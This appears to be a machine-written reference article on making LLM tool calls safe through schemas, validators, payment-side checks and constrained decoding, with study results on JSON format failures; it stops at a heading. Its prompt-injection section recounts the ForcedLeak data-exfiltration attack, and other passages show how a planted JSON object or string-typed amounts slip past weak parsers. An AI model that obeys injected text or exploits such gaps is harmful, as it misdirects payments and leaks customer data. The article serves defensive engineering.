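# Convention and structural enforcement in LLM tool use: prompting for JSON and validator-enforced contracts

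## What it means to ask for a format and what it means to enforce it

A large language model (LLM) produces text, which cannot send an email or move money by itself. A developer therefore writes a program, called the caller, that sends the model a prompt, reads its output and acts on it. The model and the caller together are usually called an agent, and the operations that the caller offers the model are called tools.

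Code can only act on output in a form it can read, and most developers also want that output to stay within certain limits. A developer can rely on convention, which means writing a rule into the prompt ("reply only in JSON", "never approve more than 50,000 dollars") and trusting the model to follow it. Or the developer can use structural enforcement, in which code outside the model's control applies the rule, so that an output that breaks it has no effect. The two are hard to tell apart when a capable model is in ordinary use. The difference appears when the model makes a mistake or when someone other than the user is steering it.

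### The tool call

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks tool use into five steps. The caller sends the model a request that contains the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model answers with a tool call, which names one tool and gives a value for each argument. The caller parses the arguments (converts them from a string into values a program can use) and runs the matching function. It then sends the function's result back to the model in a second request. The model uses that result to write its final answer, or it calls another tool and the process repeats.

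OpenAI's sample code parses the arguments on one line and runs the function with them on the next, with no check in between. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so the model receives them as text.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A conventional program runs the tools, either in the calling application or, for a few tools such as web search, on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic describes the arrangement as a contract between application and model, but the model's side is only a convention unless some code checks the arguments.

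### A schema for an invoice

Take an agent that approves a company's bills, an example that the technology publisher O'Reilly uses in an article on agent security. The agent reads incoming invoices and approves them by calling `approve_invoice(vendor, amount_usd)`, and the company does not want it to approve anything above 50,000 dollars. The arguments of a call arrive as JSON, a plain-text notation for data in which named fields hold strings, numbers, lists and so on:

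```json
{"vendor": "Acme", "amount_usd": 4800}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of the data that a program will allow. The common language for writing one is JSON Schema, whose documents "describe and constrain other JSON documents", in the words of the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft in progress at the body that develops internet standards. For the invoice agent it might look like this:

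```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "vendor": {"type": "string"},
    "amount_usd": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000}
  },
  "required": ["vendor", "amount_usd"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The arguments must consist of exactly these two fields. The vendor can be any string, and the amount must be a number from 0 to 50,000, inclusive. Under JSON Schema's *Numeric types*, a number in quotation marks is a string, so `"4800"` fails even though a person would understand it as an amount.

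A schema is only a document, so enforcing it takes a validator, which is code that accepts or rejects a value based on the schema and any other rules the developer adds. A value that conforms to the schema is schema-valid, which means only that its form is correct. If the invoice is for 4,800 dollars and the model writes 48,000, the call is schema-valid but wrong. The vendor field accepts free text, so an invented company name also passes, as does a paragraph of instructions meant for the next model that reads the field.

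None of this works on prose. Suppose the model writes "Please settle Acme's balance, about 1.2 million". A search for digits finds 1.2, which is below 50,000. The developer can patch that case, and then "a little over a million", but there will always be other phrasings to handle. O'Reilly concludes that only another language model can parse open language, and a check that depends on a second model has the same weakness as the first. Anthropic gives similar advice for the sake of reliability, saying that a developer who is writing a search pattern to extract a decision from the model's text should have made that decision a tool call.

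The model can still read inputs such as emails and scanned bills. It extracts a vendor and an amount, and deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, decides whether to pass them on. The defence in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, similarly applies fixed rules to the tool's name, its arguments and the session state before a call executes. Some decisions, such as whether an email is phishing, are judgments with no useful typed form. For these, O'Reilly relies instead on reversible actions and human review.

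### One limit in four places

The limit of 50,000 dollars can be set in the system prompt, in the schema, in a validator inside the caller, or in the payment service that moves the money. A model that complies with its instructions stays under the limit in all four cases. The choice matters when a model misreads an invoice for 4,800.00 dollars as 480,000 and overlooks the limit, or when it follows an order in a document to approve 1,200,000 dollars. The schema has two rows in the table below because it can work in two different ways.

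| Where the limit stands | Who must behave | The model that errs | The model that follows the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model, on every call | Agent approves 480,000 | Agent approves 1,200,000 |
| Schema, as text the model reads | The model, on every call | Agent approves 480,000 | Agent approves 1,200,000 |
| Schema, applied while the model writes | The model's provider, and the developer who switches this on | Agent may approve a wrong sum up to 50,000 | Agent may approve up to 50,000 |
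| Validator in the caller | The caller's developers | Caller refuses | Caller refuses |
| Payment service | The service's operator | Service refuses | Service refuses |

How often a model breaks a rule in its prompt depends on the model and the rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured this for a 26-billion-parameter customer-service agent with an airline's written policy in its prompt. Even though nobody attacked the agent, 234 of the 353 calls that changed something, such as a booking, broke the policy (66.3%). When a gate in code checked each call first, 3 of 116 did. Much of the first figure depends on how one reads a clause about asking the customer for confirmation, and a more permissive reading lowers it to 36.8%. A single dollar limit is an easier rule to follow than an airline's rebooking policy, and a stronger model would presumably break both less often, but the company would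 still be relying on the model to comply.

The schema is the least predictable of the four places, because the same line, `"maximum": 50000`, can have different effects. By default it may only be prompt text, and OpenAI calls adherence in that mode "best effort". With `strict: true`, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema as the model writes. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* shows numeric limits working in this mode, except for fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a customer's data. Anthropic's decoder does not support numeric limits, and according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a raw schema containing `maximum` produces an error. Most of the company's helper libraries avoid the error by deleting the keyword and copying the limit into the field's description, which puts it back into the prompt. Some of them also check the reply against the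 original schema, which is the only step that enforces the limit.

Strict mode is also easy to set incorrectly. OpenAI leaves it off by default on one of its two APIs. On the other, if the developer omits the setting and strict mode can't handle the schema, the API falls back to best effort, and the only sign is a field in the response.

Strict mode eliminates a whole class of format errors. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a number of passengers and gets `"two"` or `"2"` instead of 2. A refusal, or an answer cut off at the length limit, may still not match the schema, so the caller has to check for both. More important for the invoice agent, the decoder prevents the model from writing 1,200,000 dollars but doesn't reject the call, so the model may write another amount, perhaps 50,000 or 12,000. The caller receives this as a normal call, with no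 trace of the amount specified in the document.

The caller can run a validator after parsing the arguments and before running the function. In O'Reilly's version of the case, the agent proposes paying Acme 1,200,000 dollars. The validator compares the sum with the limit, discards the action before it reaches the payment service, and notifies a person. A validator can also check the arguments against data that the model does not control. It can look the vendor up in the company's registry and compare the amount with the balance in the company's books rather than the figure in the email. That comparison catches the 48,000 written for 4,800, which a limit alone would let through. The validator should also fail closed, so that the caller takes no action if the registry is offline or the amount is missing.

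This leaves the checking to the caller's developers. Suppose their check is "if the amount is a number above 50,000, refuse". The string `"1200000"` is not a number, so it passes, and if the payment function converts strings to numbers, the payment goes through. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tests evasions of this sort on four validators of increasing strictness. Of 33 attack variants that worked, a plain list of permitted tools would admit 27, naive checks on the arguments 18, hardened checks 6, and a validator that tied each call to the user's task 1.

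Rules can also block actions they should allow. When Yu and colleagues had a language model translate written policies into rules, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the lookups the agent needs to authenticate users. Their compiler repaired or rejected such rules before the gate used them. Still, on a separate set of 16 banking tasks without any attack, the agent completed 70.8% with the finished gate and 79.2% without it, although the difference could be chance with so few tasks.

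Finally, the payment service can refuse any approval above 50,000 dollars that arrives under the agent's credentials. This works even if the caller's validator has a bug or a colleague later writes a second program that skips it. It also works if the agent can run its own code and contact the service directly, a case where O'Reilly concedes that checking tool calls alone is not enough. However, the service receives only a vendor and an amount, without the invoice or conversation behind them, so the finer rules belong in the caller. A company can use all four places at once, and the sentence in the prompt then still helps the agent avoid calls that would fail.

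### The compromised model

The document with the instruction to pay 1,200,000 dollars is an example of prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists the theft of private data through later tool calls as one aim of prompt injection. These attacks work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same stream of tokens, with no hard boundary between them.

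O'Reilly recounts an attack of this kind, ForcedLeak, which researchers at Noma disclosed in September 2025. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An attacker typed instructions into the description field of a public enquiry form, and the agent read them when an employee asked it to process the enquiry. The agent did what the employee wanted but also sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. The code enforced the trusted-domain rule correctly, but the list was out of date.

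Injected text is only one possible cause. Somebody may have tampered with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, or the model may depart from its instructions with no outsider involved. The caller doesn't need to find out which, because the same call arrives in each case. It therefore makes sense to define a compromised model as one whose output we must assume an attacker has chosen. Aljumaily and colleagues built this assumption into a simulation in which the model obeys the attacker with probability 1 and tries every variant of every attack in a library.

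Every defence in the prompt failed against that model in 100% of the simulated attacks. This is close to true by definition, because the model was assumed to ignore such defences. The result for the strictest validator is more informative. With that validator in place, the model achieved none of the actions rated severe in the study, such as changing a machine's settings, but it got some unauthorised effect in 23% of episodes. Examples include a false report and a phishing link in an email that the task allowed. A human reviewer without a validator did badly, because the model could repeat a request until the reviewer made a mistake.

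Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small, real models from the Qwen2.5 family against a fixed set of attacks. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the strictest validator let 1.3% and 7.7% through. Marking the untrusted text and adding a second model as a detector cut the rate at which the models obeyed the attacker to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. These softer measures worked better than the validator on the larger model, but they give no assurance against an attacker who adapts or a model that no longer responds to prompts at all.

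The test for any design is therefore to assume the model emits the worst output it can and work out what the program does with it. If the limit appears only in the prompt, the invoice agent approves whatever sum the attacker names. If a validator checks only the limit, the agent can approve at most $50,000 at a time, but 24 such approvals still total $1,200,000.

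## Nine models asked in a prompt for JSON

Many software projects rely on the model to return output in the right form. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 692 open-source projects that use LLMs. In 302 of them (43.6%), it flagged code that expects structured output from a model without enforcing a schema. The detector reads one file at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when the check is in another file. In a hand-labelled sample, 26 of its 30 alerts of this kind were correct, and it missed 8 of the 34 real cases.

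In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), Verma, an independent researcher, measured what happens when a caller states the schema only in the prompt and then validates the reply. Verma collected 3,997 attempts from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. The study involved no attacks on the models and did not use the companies' own schema-enforcement modes.

### The prompt and the validator

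In each run, the model answers one question in three steps. It first lists the people, places or things in the question and gives each an identifier, such as `manchester_united`. It then writes down facts about them, and finally gives an answer with a confidence score. The questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and FinanceBench, which covers finance.

Each step has its own schema, written in Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against typed definitions. An identifier must have 3 to 31 characters and start with a lower-case letter. A fact or an answer can be up to 400 characters long, and a note on how well the facts cover the question can be up to 250. The system prompt contains the schema and the instruction "Return ONLY the JSON — no markdown code fences, no prose, no explanation."

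The caller passes each reply to Pydantic. If the reply fails validation, the caller sends it back to the model with the error message and asks for a corrected version, up to three times. If the fourth attempt also fails, the run stops, so a rejected reply never reaches the next step.

The schema in the prompt is a convention, and Pydantic enforces the same schema in code. A few rules appear only in the prompt or only in the validator. The prompt requires the model to attach each fact to an identifier from the first step, but the validator checks only the identifier's pattern, so a fact about an entity that the model never listed would pass. In the last step, the validator checks the pattern of the identifiers that support the answer, but this rule isn't in the prompt. Four attempts failed on it, three of them in a single GPT-4o mini step that ran out of retries even though each error message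 included the required pattern.

Pydantic's default mode, which Verma used, is also more lenient than the JSON Schema for the invoice agent. It ignores extra fields and converts types where it can, so an amount given as the string `"4800"` would pass as a number.

### How often the attempts failed

The table covers the 3,364 attempts that used the original schemas. The other 633 tested two altered versions.

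| Model | Attempts | Failed | Failure rate | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 878 | 66.1% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 67 | 21.4% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 40 | 16.0% | Schema returned instead of data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 28 | 15.7% | Text too long or too short |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 33 | 13.6% | Identifier breaks the pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 14 | 5.3% | Identifier breaks the pattern |
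| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 13 | 4.9% | Text too long or too short |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 11 | 4.1% | Identifier breaks the pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 9 | 3.5% | Identifier breaks the pattern |

Across all 3,997 attempts the failure rate is 28.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, or 78%. Without it, the pooled rate is 9.3%. Verma ran Haiku 4.5 more often than any other model, but it made up only 17% of the runs. Its share of the attempts was higher, at 33%, because each failure leads to another attempt that may also fail. A run without mistakes takes three attempts, one per step, while Haiku 4.5 averaged eight.

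With retries, all three steps succeeded in 948 of 973 runs (97.4%). Of the 25 incomplete runs, 24 were from Haiku 4.5, which needed more than nine attempts for every run it completed. A developer who checked only whether runs finished would not see the extra attempts.

First attempts show how well the prompt works before any error message. Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 (75.7%) passed validation. None of Haiku 4.5's 475 passed, and without them the share is 90.5%.

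These rates depend on the schemas and questions as well as the models. Verma wrote the schemas and took the first questions of each dataset in order, and three of the models have usable results only on HotpotQA. Four models ran with output randomness set to zero. The other five don't accept that setting and ran at their defaults. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini overlap, so their order in the table means little. The gap between Haiku 4.5 and the other models is far too large to be sampling error.

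Sonnet 4.6 produced no code fence in 502 attempts, but the newer Sonnet 5 produced 41 in 313. A developer who had built a caller around Sonnet 4.6 could have first seen this failure after upgrading.

### What the models returned

Code written by Verma sorted the 1,126 failures by their most visible fault.

| What came back | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a Markdown code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
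| A text or list that breaks a length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| An identifier that breaks the pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| A value outside the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| An empty reply | 1 | 0.1% |

In Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, a code fence is a line of three backticks that marks the start or end of a code block. Fences make JSON look tidy in a chat window, but a JSON parser fails at the first backtick. All 681 fenced failures came from Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, even though the prompt explicitly forbade fences.

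Some models returned a copy of the schema, with keys such as `properties` and `required`, instead of data. The copy is valid JSON but contains no answer. GPT-4o returned the schema in 29 of its 70 first attempts at the final step and in none of its first attempts at the other two steps.

Identifiers that failed the pattern check could still be reasonable as language. One of the GPT-5.6 models had to write an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. It wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which breaks the rule that an identifier starts with a letter. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task included no instruction to choose that form.

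The length failures depended as much on the schema's limits as on the model. Sonnet 4.6's overlong coverage notes had 251 to 315 characters, and the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked the model's 178 stored replies with higher limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. The original limit was still right if the downstream program has room for only 250 characters. Anthropic's constrained decoding doesn't enforce string lengths either, so the caller would still need to check them.

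A caller that parsed JSON but had no schema would have caught the fences, the prose and the empty reply. It would have accepted the other 435 outputs, including the copied schemas. Verma could count those failures only because a validator compared every reply with the full set of rules.

The category counts depend on definitions that one person wrote and checked. In a blind test, Verma labelled 100 failures by hand and agreed with the code on 69. None of the 31 disagreements showed that the code had misapplied the definitions. In 18 of them, Pydantic had recorded a length violation that Verma couldn't confirm by eye. The test does not affect the failure rates, because Pydantic alone determined whether a reply passed.

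Verma also did not check whether the answers were correct. A wrong answer of the right length counts as a success, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.5% failure rate includes only malformed replies.

### Removing the fence

Deleting the backticks fixed fewer than half of the fenced replies. Verma removed them from all 681 stored replies and validated what was inside, and 327 (48.0%) passed. All but 27 of the other 354 broke a length limit. Of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies, 37 passed, compared with 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640.

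The fence also makes the retry less useful. Pydantic can't parse a reply that starts with backticks, so it reports a syntax error and never checks the lengths. Of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, 354 (32.2%) contained only the syntax error, although the JSON inside the fence also broke another rule.

Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around the JSON in all 475 of its first attempts. After the first error message, 240 second attempts passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onwards, no attempt had a fence and every failure was a length violation. In the 24 steps that ran out of attempts, the same field had been too long from the start. In 23 of those steps, the length error first appeared in the error message after the third attempt, which left one attempt to correct it.

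Verma recommends removing the fence before validation and basing the error message on what remains. With this change, all 354 messages would have named the hidden fault. Verma did not test it, so we don't know whether it would have reduced failures. Retries eventually led to a valid reply for 679 of the 704 failed first attempts, but the study can't separate the effect of the error message from that of retrying, because every retry included the message.

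If the model were compromised, the retry loop would give the attacker up to four tries at each step, with an explanation of every rejection. The validator would still reject anything that broke a rule, but the attacker would find gaps in the rules more easily.

### A sterner prompt

Developers often respond to format errors by rewriting the prompt. Verma tried two new versions of the prompt on Haiku 4.5 with HotpotQA questions. One used capital letters and warned that the caller would reject any reply starting with backticks or prose. The other kept the original wording and added two examples, a correct reply and a fenced reply labelled as incorrect. Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* recommends examples because they work better than abstract instructions.

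| | Original prompt | Sterner prompt | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| All failures | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Failures with a fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Failures on length, no fence | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length violations, with or without a fence | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

Both alternative prompts had lower failure rates than the original, but the comparison is weak. Each had only 30 runs, against 134 for the original, and Verma ran them after the original batch had finished. The questions were not matched, so easier questions or the later date could explain the difference, as could the wording. Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is better. Even if the rates are taken at face value, half of all attempts with the best of the three prompts failed.

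The table is more useful as a warning about how to read such tests. Adding examples barely changed the rate of length violations, which went from 37.8% to 36.9% when violations inside fences are counted. Visible length failures still rose from 14.4% to 22.7% because the model used fewer fences, which let Pydantic check more of the overlong text.

### Finding the JSON in a longer reply

Besides removing a code fence, many callers search the reply for something that looks like JSON, repair it if necessary and use the result. Each repair is a guess about the intended output, and it can change what the program does.

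LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, includes a parser of this kind. It first tries to read the whole reply. If that fails, it takes everything after the first code fence. It also closes open strings and brackets, and then deletes characters from the end until the text parses. Suppose the invoice agent reaches its output limit while writing an amount of 4800, and the reply ends like this:

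```text
{"vendor": "Acme", "amount_usd": 48
```

The parser adds the missing brace and returns a payment of 48 dollars. A related LangChain function checks that the expected keys are present but doesn't check their values, so it accepts the result. A strict parser would have rejected the reply.

Other repairs change names or values. *GutenOCR* (2026), which evaluates models that read text from page images, treats any key containing "text" or "label" as the text field and moves coordinates outside the image to its edge. These repairs are sensible for scoring models that format their output differently. But if the invoice agent similarly moved out-of-range amounts to the nearest limit, it would turn a request for 1,200,000 dollars into an approval for 50,000.

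The caller also has to choose when a reply contains more than one object. Verma describes taking the first JSON object as a common engineering response to format failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this rule to read the verdicts of a model that judges other models' replies. Now suppose an attacker hides a ready-made JSON object in an invoice, and the invoice agent's model notices it and reports it:

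```text
The invoice contains this block, which I have ignored:
{"vendor": "Northgate", "amount_usd": 49000}
Approved payment:
{"vendor": "Acme", "amount_usd": 4800}
```

A caller that takes the first object approves 49,000 dollars for Northgate. The object is schema-valid and the amount is under the limit. The injection succeeds because of the parser, even though the model resisted it. LangChain's parser also takes the first object if each object has its own fence, because it starts at the first fence and removes text from the end.

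Taking the last object doesn't solve the problem, because an object's position doesn't show whether the model wrote it as a decision or copied it from a document. When a reply has no explicit answer tag, *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully models reason, picks the answer candidate that ends latest in the text, to capture the model's final conclusion. A rule like this would work for the reply above, but it would fail if the model approved Acme's payment before quoting the suspicious block.

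A safer rule is to remove a fence only at the start and end of the reply and require everything in between to be a single object. The Northgate reply then fails, and the caller can ask again. Verma's fence removal works this way, and the results suggest that the strictness rejects few usable replies. Only nine of the 1,126 failures had prose before the JSON, so searching for an object inside a longer reply could have recovered at most those nine. The rule can't help if the model returns only the attacker's object. For that, the caller needs the checks on vendor and balance described earlier.

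A caller that stops retrying needs a default, which its designer has to choose. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a simulation whose script retries up to ten times and can then record "GREEN" as the model's choice. The stress-testing study of model safety instead labels an unreadable verdict "unknown" and scores it as a failure. Neither default affected the main results, since the simulation's main model produced no parsing failures and the safety study had no unreadable verdicts among 72,620. In an agent that pays invoices, the only default that fails closed is to make no payment.

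## OpenAI's Structured Outputs: a schema enforced while the model writes

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model writes, whereas a validator can only reject a bad reply after the model has written it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, and a separate program called the decoder picks the next token from those the schema allows. OpenAI began selling this in August 2024 as Structured Outputs.

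### From JSON mode to strict schemas

Before Structured Outputs, OpenAI's customers could request structured data through function calling or JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 to make valid JSON more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that JSON mode did not guarantee that output would match a particular schema. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post on the launch that neither method was certain to return even valid JSON, although in his experience they usually did.

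Customers could not add the missing guarantee themselves. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all tokens at every step, and that OpenAI's API did not reveal them. People who ran open models on their own machines could already use the technique.

In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) matched the schema in under 40% of cases. The newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand schemas, reached 93% without constrained decoding and 100% with it. Training had made the model much better at following the convention, and constrained decoding eliminated the remaining failures.

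Google's response schema and Anthropic's JSON outputs are similar to OpenAI's Structured Outputs. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, describes all three as variants of one design, in which the provider compiles the schema into a grammar and restricts which tokens the model can generate at each step. Each supports only part of JSON Schema. Developers who use these models through an agent framework may not get this enforcement. According to *ClaimDB* (2026), some leading frameworks only simulate structured output by prompting the model to call a predefined tool for its final answer, even where real enforcement is available.

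### How the decoder blocks a token

The decoder first converts the schema into a form it can check at every step. A finite-state machine is enough for simple schemas. It has a fixed set of states, and each state lists the characters that may come next and the state each one leads to. The open-source library Outlines works this way. A finite-state machine can't keep track of unlimited nesting, so it may fail to match the brackets in deeply nested JSON. OpenAI therefore uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules in which a rule may refer to itself. OpenAI's example is a schema for a web page whose components can contain further components. A parser, the program that applies the grammar, keeps a stack of the brackets and fields still open.

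The parser works in units such as a brace, a string or a number, but the model's tokens don't always line up with those units. At the start of a reply, for example, the model can write a brace alone or a single token that joins a brace to a quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in such systems. For every token in the vocabulary, the decoder has to determine whether the text so far plus that token could still be completed into a valid reply. In OpenAI's example, a brace alone no longer fits the schema once the model has written `{"val`.

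The tokens that pass form the allowed set, A. Write p(t) for the probability the model gives to token t after the prompt and the text so far. The decoder replaces it with q(t):

```text
Z    = the sum of p(t) over all tokens t in A
q(t) = p(t) / Z    if t is in A
q(t) = 0           if t is not in A
```

Setting the other tokens to zero is called masking. Dividing by Z, or renormalisation, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

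Suppose the invoice agent's model has written `{"vendor": "Acme", "amount_usd": ` and the next token must be a digit. To keep the numbers small, let four tokens share all the probability:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.55 | No | 0 |
| `$` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `4` | 0.24 | Yes | 0.80 |
| `1` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.20 |

Here Z is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. Without the mask, the model would most likely have written the string `"4800"`, which the schema forbids. The mask forces it to write a number, and `4` is still four times as likely as `1`. After the decoder picks a digit, the parser moves to a state that allows another digit, a decimal point or the closing brace.

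In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), two of five small models wrote the prices from a shop receipt as strings, some with a dollar sign, and scored zero on the task. With masking, both wrote the correct prices as numbers and got full marks.

The extra work doesn't have to slow the model down much. OpenAI said at the launch that a typical new schema took under 10 seconds to process and a complex one up to a minute, and that it saved the result for later requests. Among open-source engines, Chavan measured 4 to 8 milliseconds of preparation with XGrammar and an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds with Outlines, depending on the model. Masking can also save time, because when only one continuation is legal, such as the next field name, an engine can insert it without running the model.

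### Why masking changes the odds

A caller could also get valid output by letting the model write freely and resending the same prompt until a reply is valid. Accepted replies would keep the model's relative probabilities, so a valid reply that the model is twice as likely to write as another would appear twice as often. Masking doesn't preserve these proportions, because the decoder checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one.

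Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *The Parser Already Knows* with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar allows `00000` and all 16 strings that begin with 1. The model assigns the same probability to all 32 possible strings, so discarding the invalid ones would give each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. With masking, both digits are legal at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The grammar then permits only zeros, so `00000` has a probability of 1/2.

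The excess arises because masking divides the model's original probability for a complete output by the product of all the Z values along the way, and that product varies between outputs. For `00000`, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every Z is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Discarding invalid replies would instead divide the probabilities of all 17 valid outputs by the same number, 17/32.

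In a tool call, this can produce a wrong value that looks fine. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that would normally write "89,000" where the schema requires a number. The decoder blocks the comma after 89, and the model may continue to 890000.

An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that one method of estimating this chance can need thousands of samples to start converging. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict it from the parser's state. On grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap to the correct distribution, was about four to five times smaller than with plain masking,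 and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. OpenAI's announcement describes plain masking.

### Gaps in the guarantee

A refusal or a reply cut off at the length limit can still break the schema. OpenAI reports both in separate fields of the response, so code can detect them without searching the text. Constrained decoding can make cut-off replies more expensive. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, warned that a confused model can keep producing technically valid output without ever closing the object. This can happen in a string field with no maximum length, because the schema always permits another word. The customer then waits for the reply to reach the limit and pays for the useless tokens.

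Another exception at launch was parallel function calling, where a model issues several calls at once. Those calls might not match their schemas, so OpenAI told developers to turn parallel calling off if they needed a guaranteed match.

Schema keywords that the decoder doesn't support are harder to notice if the provider accepts the schema anyway. Databricks, which hosts models from several companies, documents that it does not enforce size limits on objects and arrays, and lists `maxLength`, which limits the length of a string, among the affected keywords.

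Some rules can't be written in the schema. JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing the values of two fields, so it can't require that a meeting end after it starts or that a discount be smaller than the price. A schema also doesn't describe the user's whole request. One of Chavan's tasks asked for a web search and an email, but the schema required only a list of at least one call. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote only the search, with or without masking. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still earned full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parameters were present.

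### How many real schemas the decoders can handle

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 JSON schemas from public code repositories, function-calling data, server configurations and other sources. They tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google, recording whether each system accepted a schema and then whether it generated valid output. The table shows the results for four of the collections. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of schemas accepted and the second is the percentage that led to valid output.

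| System | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| Llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
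| Google Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 | under 1 |

The open-source engines all ran the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The test also counted a schema as failed if preparation or generation took more than 40 seconds, which especially hurt Outlines. Guidance did best overall, and the benchmark comes from the Guidance project's own repository.

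Every system did well on simple tool calls. The companies' services refused most of the complicated schemas, but their output for the ones they accepted was almost always valid. This is inconvenient for developers, but they usually get a refusal rather than invalid output. XGrammar, by contrast, accepted 69% of the hard schemas and produced valid output for 28%.

An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it, and the rules it doesn't enforce are then only conventions. Geng and colleagues also tested for this with the JSON Schema maintainers' test suite, which has examples of valid and invalid data for each feature of the language. They checked whether each engine could generate the valid examples and block the invalid ones in 45 categories. XGrammar had errors preparing schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance had such errors in 25 and let invalid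 data through in 1.

These figures are from early 2025, and Verma notes that providers' enforcement varies by version as well as by company. Later tests are smaller and less uniform. In September 2026 Chavan reported that five models had validity rates between 79% and 100% on 14 hand-written tasks without masking, and 100% with either Outlines or XGrammar. *ExtractBench* found that the providers' structured modes lowered the share of valid replies on its complex schemas, and attributes this to a mismatch between such schemas and what the services were built for.

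*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared three commercial models with and without provider enforcement on 115 items, with the schema in the prompt both times. With enforcement, the share of replies that passed as JSON rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. That drop is only seven replies, so it may not reflect how GPT-5.4 performs in general. No model reached 100% even with enforcement. OpenAI's current documentation lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits of Structured Outputs, but a caller that moves money shouldn't rely on that.

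### Whether the constraint makes answers worse

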